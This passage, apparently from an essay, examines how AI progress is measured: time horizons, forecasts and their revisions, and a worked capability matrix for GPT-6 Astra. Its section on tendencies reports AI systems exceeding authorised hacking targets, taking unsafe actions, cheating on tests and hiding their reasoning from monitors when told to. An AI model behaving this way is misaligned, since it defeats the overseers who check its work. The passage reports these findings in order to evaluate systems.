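A more serious problem is that successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

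### How long a horizon would be enough?

Even a perfectly measured trend can't give a date without an endpoint. Lifland and Jurkovic also made a simpler forecast by extending METR's trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put this at about six weeks of human work, and Lifland at ten working years. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long, so reaching it takes about six more doublings, or more than two years at their assumed doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, which moves the forecast date by about five years.

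More data on the trend doesn't show where the threshold should be. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to the full automation of coding. They began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Long tasks in tests and at work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can mark the result. METR also compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, who often take longer than an experienced employee would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. An evaluator therefore can't use a one-week horizon in software to fill in the other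 rows of a matrix.

Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap even in technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, performance on real work would trail performance on benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between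 June and October 2026.

Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from the Epoch index. Impossible tasks could also shorten the internal horizons. If no one can complete 15% of the requests at a company, an AI system has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. These problems make the factor of 33 uncertain, but they don't explain the very uneven results that OpenAI reported.

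METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer. FutureSearch had expected this gap to take the longest to close.

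### When the list changes

A gap can shrink or grow because someone changed the criteria. Suppose there are 100 relevant abilities and current systems have 80. A researcher who lists only the 20 missing ones will score those systems at 0%. If later systems gain ten of the 20, the score rises to 50%, although their share of all the abilities has risen only from 80% to 90%. If the researcher then replaces the ten completed items with new failures, the score returns to 0%, although no system has become worse.

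The gap can also shrink without any change in the systems, if a forecaster lowers the threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumed that horizons double every four months, so this change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months. He disclosed the change, and it was a reasonable response to new evidence.

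The group had also changed what it was forecasting. In 2025 it was a "superhuman coder", which had to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. By 2026 it was an "automated coder", which a company would value so highly that it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A chart that shows both sets of dates is therefore comparing forecasts of different things.

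New tests can change old ratings. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but a chart that mixed the two versions could still show a jump caused by the change of tests. Outdated ratings can instead hide real progress. The OECD's levels describe the AI of November 2024, so a gap based on them stays the same however much AI improves.

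A vague criterion is easier to declare met. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its target of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that occasionally finishes such a task might pass. The 46% success rate on much shorter tasks suggests that the target would not have been met if the definition had required reliability.

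### A countdown that slowed near the end

Thompson, who keeps the list of superintelligence achievements, also publishes *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*. He sets the countdown's percentage himself and gives a reason for each change. The percentage rose from 92% in March 2025 to 96% in November, and at that pace it would have reached 100% in July 2026. Instead, it stayed at 97% from January to June and reached 98% in July.

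The countdown slowed because of the tests that remained. Thompson's definition of AGI requires a physical body, and one of them is whether a robot can assemble IKEA furniture. When language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, he left the countdown at 94%. A year later, he raised it for a Google DeepMind system that controls humanoid robots. That system succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, so he kept the furniture test open.

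Other people thought the countdown should already have reached 100%. In March 2026, when it stood at 97%, Gubrud wrote, "I invented the term, and I say we have achieved AGI." His 1997 definition didn't require a system to resemble a person. The remaining 3% depended on whether AGI needs hands, so progress in mathematics couldn't have closed the gap.

### How dated forecasts turned out

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. Forecasters surveyed by Epoch AI expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that progress would be fast enough to produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025,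 but GPT-5's was just over two hours.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

Other forecasts have predicted slower progress than occurred. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so that result alone was weak evidence against her forecast. The time horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is much stronger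 evidence that she was right to revise it.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has made forecasting errors in both directions. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the scenario's fastest curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier models had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

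In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

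METR was unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders couldn't check much of the evidence because the public report was heavily redacted. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Ten days later, METR reported that models had failed to design a single evaluation its staff found useful. The forecast will come true only if models close that gap, and every other gap that remains in white-collar work, in little more than a year.

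## How do you build a matrix, and how do you check someone else's?

The maker of a matrix should settle the rules before looking at any scores, because it is easy to choose rules that favour a result one already knows. Suppose a theoretical physics institute wants to decide which parts of a research project it can leave to GPT-6 Astra for weeks at a time. It could work in this order:

1. State the decision the matrix will serve. The institute wants to delegate work, so it should rate the whole product its staff would use, including the tools.
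2. Write each criterion so that a system could fail it. "Has functional memory" is too vague to fail. "Does a task better a month after learning it than a copy with its memory wiped" is not.
3. Fix the rows. The institute can take them from a record of what its staff did on a past project.
4. Name the human group. For calculation, long projects and discovery, it is physicists with a doctorate working in their own specialty. For the other rows, it is adults with at least an upper secondary education.
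5. Set the evidence rule. In this example, results from other models can support only a low-confidence rating, and high confidence requires people to have done the same tasks. If the only evidence is a developer's own test with no human comparison, the entry is "unknown".
6. Rate with a range. "Similar" means within the middle half of the human group, and "below" and "above" mean outside it.
7. Have two people rate every row separately, and publish both ratings where they differ. With only six rows, one changed rating can move kappa a long way, so a list of the disagreements is more useful.
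8. Record the date, the model version and the harness.
9. Write down what result would change each rating.

GPT-6.2 Astra is newer, but outside researchers have had longer to test GPT-6 Astra.

### Expert calculation

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for the hardest problems they could devise that had definite, unpublished answers. Contributors often adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem changed a paper's five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one, and one of the paper's authors needed about a day to redo the calculation.

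Five AI agents tried all 50 problems once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 89% to almost 100%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because some of the problems are linked. GLM 5.3 did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in one linked set and carried it through the rest.

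Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Rechecking only the disagreements can inflate a score, because nobody notices an answer that is wrong in the same way as the key. Such a match is unlikely to happen by accident, but some contributors had used AI to solve their problems, so the key and Astra could share a mistake.

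Other physics tests seem to contradict this result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that Astra did no better. In a separate audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong and found that most of the faults lay in the reference solutions, the questions or the grading. After corrections, Sol solved 94.4% of the 54 CritPt challenges that the physicists kept. A challenge counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so extra attempts may explain part of the rise. Even so, a rater who relied on the original CritPt score would probably have rated Astra much too low.

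Nobody gave the 50 *TheoPhysEval* problems to a sample of physicists. The closest human comparison is with the contributors, who got several of their own problems wrong at first. Astra failed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and whose solution depended partly on wordplay on the question's terms. A rating of "similar to above" with medium confidence seems fair. The rating would fall if Astra did much worse on new problems from physicists outside the contributors' network.

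The rating covers only calculation. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first build a theory and find a question worth asking. They add that, in their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard.

### Long-term memory

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in inputs of about 500,000 to a million tokens. But the model has the whole text in its input during that test, so the score doesn't measure what it would remember a month later. For longer work, Astra can keep notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in its input. The institute needs to know whether these records improve later work.

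One way to test whether a system learns from earlier tasks is to compare it with a copy whose memory is wiped before every task. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does this with coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, each with a hidden rule. Over 200 rounds, a system meets 25 rules eight times each, always with a new grid, so it can't reuse an old answer. It gets one penalty point for each wrong answer or worked example, and 16 if it fails. The researchers then freeze its memory and give it 100 new grids with the old rules and 100 puzzles with rules it has never seen.

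The table shows how much of the cost each system saved compared with its memoryless copy:

| System | Old rules, new grids | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, with automatic replay of old examples | 44% | −2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, retrained during the run | 57% | 29% |

The savings of 12% and 7% are small enough to be due to chance. GLM saved less when it wrote its own notes than when a program stored the examples it had already paid for. Only retraining clearly helped with new rules. These models are small or inexpensive, though, and Astra might use its notes better.

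Tests with stronger models have found some learning, but not much. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also compared systems with memoryless versions of themselves, in six fields including software engineering and disease forecasting. The best system achieved about 25% of the possible improvement by keeping its whole history in view. Specialised memory software did worse. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on solving mysteries by asking questions. After seeing the solutions to six earlier mysteries, only Qwen 3.6 Plus did clearly better on a new one, by about 13 points out of 100. *Learning on the Job* (2026), however, reports that agents can learn from feedback in ordinary work without retraining, and that one model's stored lessons can help another.

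A test without a memoryless comparison is harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached would get similar results, passing about 46% of the levels and finishing 24% of the tasks, so these scores don't show whether Claude Code learned. If later levels are harder, a constant pass rate could mean that it did.

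The most direct evidence about Astra comes from the board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that frontier models didn't improve over 30 games. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has seen frontier models average above the median human. A higher average could come from playing better in the first game, so it doesn't show that they improve with practice. In October, Epoch AI also reported that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Discovering the card might count as learning, but using it repeatedly doesn't show that Astra would improve at a game without such a card.

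This supports a rating of "below to similar" with low confidence. The rating should rise if Astra did much better with its notes than without them on tasks that were repeated after several weeks, and improved about as much as people did on the same tasks.

### The other four rows

The main evidence on learning unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3. Both of Astra's scores are above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize also said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The rating is "similar to above" because an average doesn't show where the middle half of testers' scores ended. The rating would fall if Astra did badly in unfamiliar settings where the rules or goals kept changing.

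Visual perception is marked "unknown". OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a computer screen. Astra also scored 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing printed string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results suggest large improvements, but OpenAI gives no human scores for either test. The institute could replace "unknown" with a rating by testing Astra and a sample of adults on the same graphs and photographs.

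On long projects, Astra sometimes undoes its own work. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a robot task in which Astra put away a laptop and hung headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off and ran out of time before rehanging them. Physics projects involve different skills, but Sous describes similar problems in research, where frontier models forget established work and make inconsistent choices. Astra's time horizon on software tasks, about a working week, is also far shorter than a project lasting several months. The rating is "below", with low confidence because none of this evidence compares Astra with physicists. The rating would rise if independent physicists judged several of Astra's complete projects to be as good as their colleagues' work.

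The judges should look at the whole project, because a good final result can hide poor performance earlier on. Cheng and colleagues had models run a simulated vending business for 365 days. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished one test with a profit of $495, but because it recovered late, its running total averaged over the test was a $10 loss.

For original discovery, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, gave Astra 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Four AI models then judged its solutions:

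| Judge | Problems judged solved by Astra |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra, scored both OpenAI models higher than any other judge did, and scored all five models from other companies lower. This may be favouritism, or OpenAI's models may write arguments that are easier for Sol to follow. Either way, a matrix should report the range, 9% to 15%, and not only the average, 14%.

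Few physicists could solve even nine open problems from such varied fields with at most 12 hours for each. OpenAI also reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The rating is "similar to above" because the AI judges may have missed errors and Li and colleagues chose the problems for Astra. The rating would fall if experts found serious mistakes in most of the accepted solutions.

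### The finished matrix

This is the result for GPT-6 Astra on December 5, 2026. It contains one rater's entries, so the institute would still need a second person to rate each row separately.

| Criterion | Evidence | Conditions | Source | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness and Provider Adapter, one run each | ARC Prize | Similar to above | Medium |
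| Expert calculation | 49 of 50 problems | Codex with web search, one run | Chandra and colleagues | Similar to above | Medium |
| Visual perception | 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro | No tools, no human scores | OpenAI | Unknown | – |
| Long-term memory | Little benefit from a model's own notes; high board game scores | Notes tested on other models; games don't isolate learning | Lenton and colleagues; Epoch AI | Below to similar | Low |
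| Long projects | Finished steps undone; established work forgotten | Robot tasks; a physicist's experience with frontier models | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*; Sous | Below | Low |
| Original discovery | 9 to 15 of 82 open problems | Codex without web search, AI judges | Li and colleagues | Similar to above | Medium |

The institute could reasonably give Astra well-defined calculations, especially if someone can check the answers. It shouldn't leave a whole project to Astra for weeks. Staff should run their own trial before relying on Astra to read graphs. An average of the six rows wouldn't have helped with any of these decisions.

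The rows with the lowest ratings also have the weakest evidence, partly because some of the abilities they cover, such as memory over several months, take months to test.

### If the target is superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets the bar well above the best person at each task, not at a typical physicist or adult, so most of the ratings change:

| Criterion | Much better than the best people? | Reason |
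|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | Unknown | ARC Prize's baseline is the median successful player |
| Expert calculation | Unknown | Experts can solve these problems too, so a perfect score wouldn't show a large lead |
| Visual perception | Unknown | OpenAI gives no human scores |
| Long-term memory | Not met | Even the top of the range is only similar to ordinary adults |
| Long projects | Not met | Astra rates below typical physicists |
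| Original discovery | Unknown | It isn't clear how hard the best people had tried to solve these problems |

Three of the four "unknown" entries are for Astra's strongest rows. Even scores of 100% on those tests wouldn't settle the question. If the two "not met" entries are right, they are enough to rule out superintelligence under this definition. A system that couldn't manage a long project would be unlikely to outperform the best researchers in practically every field.

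### Keep tendencies in a separate table

A system's capabilities are the things it can do, which may differ from its tendencies, the things it usually does. For example, a system might be able to solve a problem honestly but still cheat because cheating is quicker. Burnell and colleagues call tendencies "propensities" and leave them out of their cognitive profiles, although they consider them critical for deciding how to use a system.

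If the institute added a row for honesty and averaged the matrix, a higher score in mathematics could offset more cheating. That combination should worry the institute more, because a skilled cheat is harder to catch. The institute could also give a weak system too much credit for honesty, since the system may behave well only because it can't find a way to cheat.

OpenAI published these rates of unwanted behaviour, for which lower is better:

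| Tendency | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target in hacking tests | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe actions while using a computer | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Unsafe actions with an automatic reviewer switched on | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| False claims in an internal hallucination test | 12.2% | 4.2% |

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own models. It also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when testers told the models to avoid detection. The automatic reviewer reduced Sol's unsafe actions by about four-fifths without changing the model. A table of tendencies therefore needs to record safeguards as carefully as a capability matrix records the harness.

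The institute should still read the two tables together. For example, if a system passed a test by finding the answer key, the rater should remove that result from the capability matrix and record the cheating in the table of tendencies.

### Questions to ask about a published matrix

A reader can find most serious problems with seven questions:

1. Which system and version do the ratings describe, and on what date?
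2. What result would make a system fail each criterion?
3. Which people does the matrix compare it with?
4. What evidence is behind each cell, who produced it, and under what conditions?
5. Can you recalculate the totals from the cells?
6. Do any rows mix abilities with tendencies?
7. When a rating changes, does the maker explain why?

*ASI Benchmark*, a website that calls itself the "gold standard" for evaluating superintelligence, does badly on all of them. It lists 51 metrics in ten domains and labels each one "achieved", "in progress", "emerging" or "distant". It doesn't date the ratings or name a system, human group, test or source for any of them.

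The site also gives each domain a percentage, such as "65% complete" for agents and autonomy, without explaining the calculation. Counting the four labels as 100, 70, 40 and 10 reproduces all ten percentages. Agents and autonomy is rated 65% complete even though none of its metrics has been achieved. With these values, a domain would be 10% complete even if every metric were "distant", which the site defines as "little to no substantial progress". Counting the labels as 100, 50, 25 and 0 instead would lower the figure for agents from 65% to 46%.

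Readers can sometimes find evidence elsewhere, but they first have to decide what the metric means:

| Metric, shortened | Label | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Very long contextual memory | Achieved | OpenAI's retrieval scores for Astra support this, if it means finding details in one long input |
| Continuous learning | In progress | The results from Lenton and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues fit this label |
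| Inferring others' basic mental states | Emerging | GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind in the AGI Score in 2025, so this looks outdated |
| Debate on the nature of intelligence and consciousness | In progress | No result could settle this, because the site doesn't say what would count as success |

Many of the criteria also have little to do with superintelligence. The first criterion is advanced multilingual understanding, which a good human interpreter already has. The last domain covers safety and alignment, including whether a system would take the initiative to reduce existential risks it poses. That is at least partly a matter of how the system tends to behave rather than what it can do, so a system could appear closer to superintelligence by behaving better.

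Some of the rows could be fixed. Metric 9, "Persistent Agents with Functional Long-term Memory & Adaptive Planning", combines memory and planning, which need separate rows. For memory, the site could require an agent to complete returning tasks after a month at half the cost of a copy with its memory wiped. The site could then name the agent, publish the tasks and both costs, and give the same tasks to a group of people.
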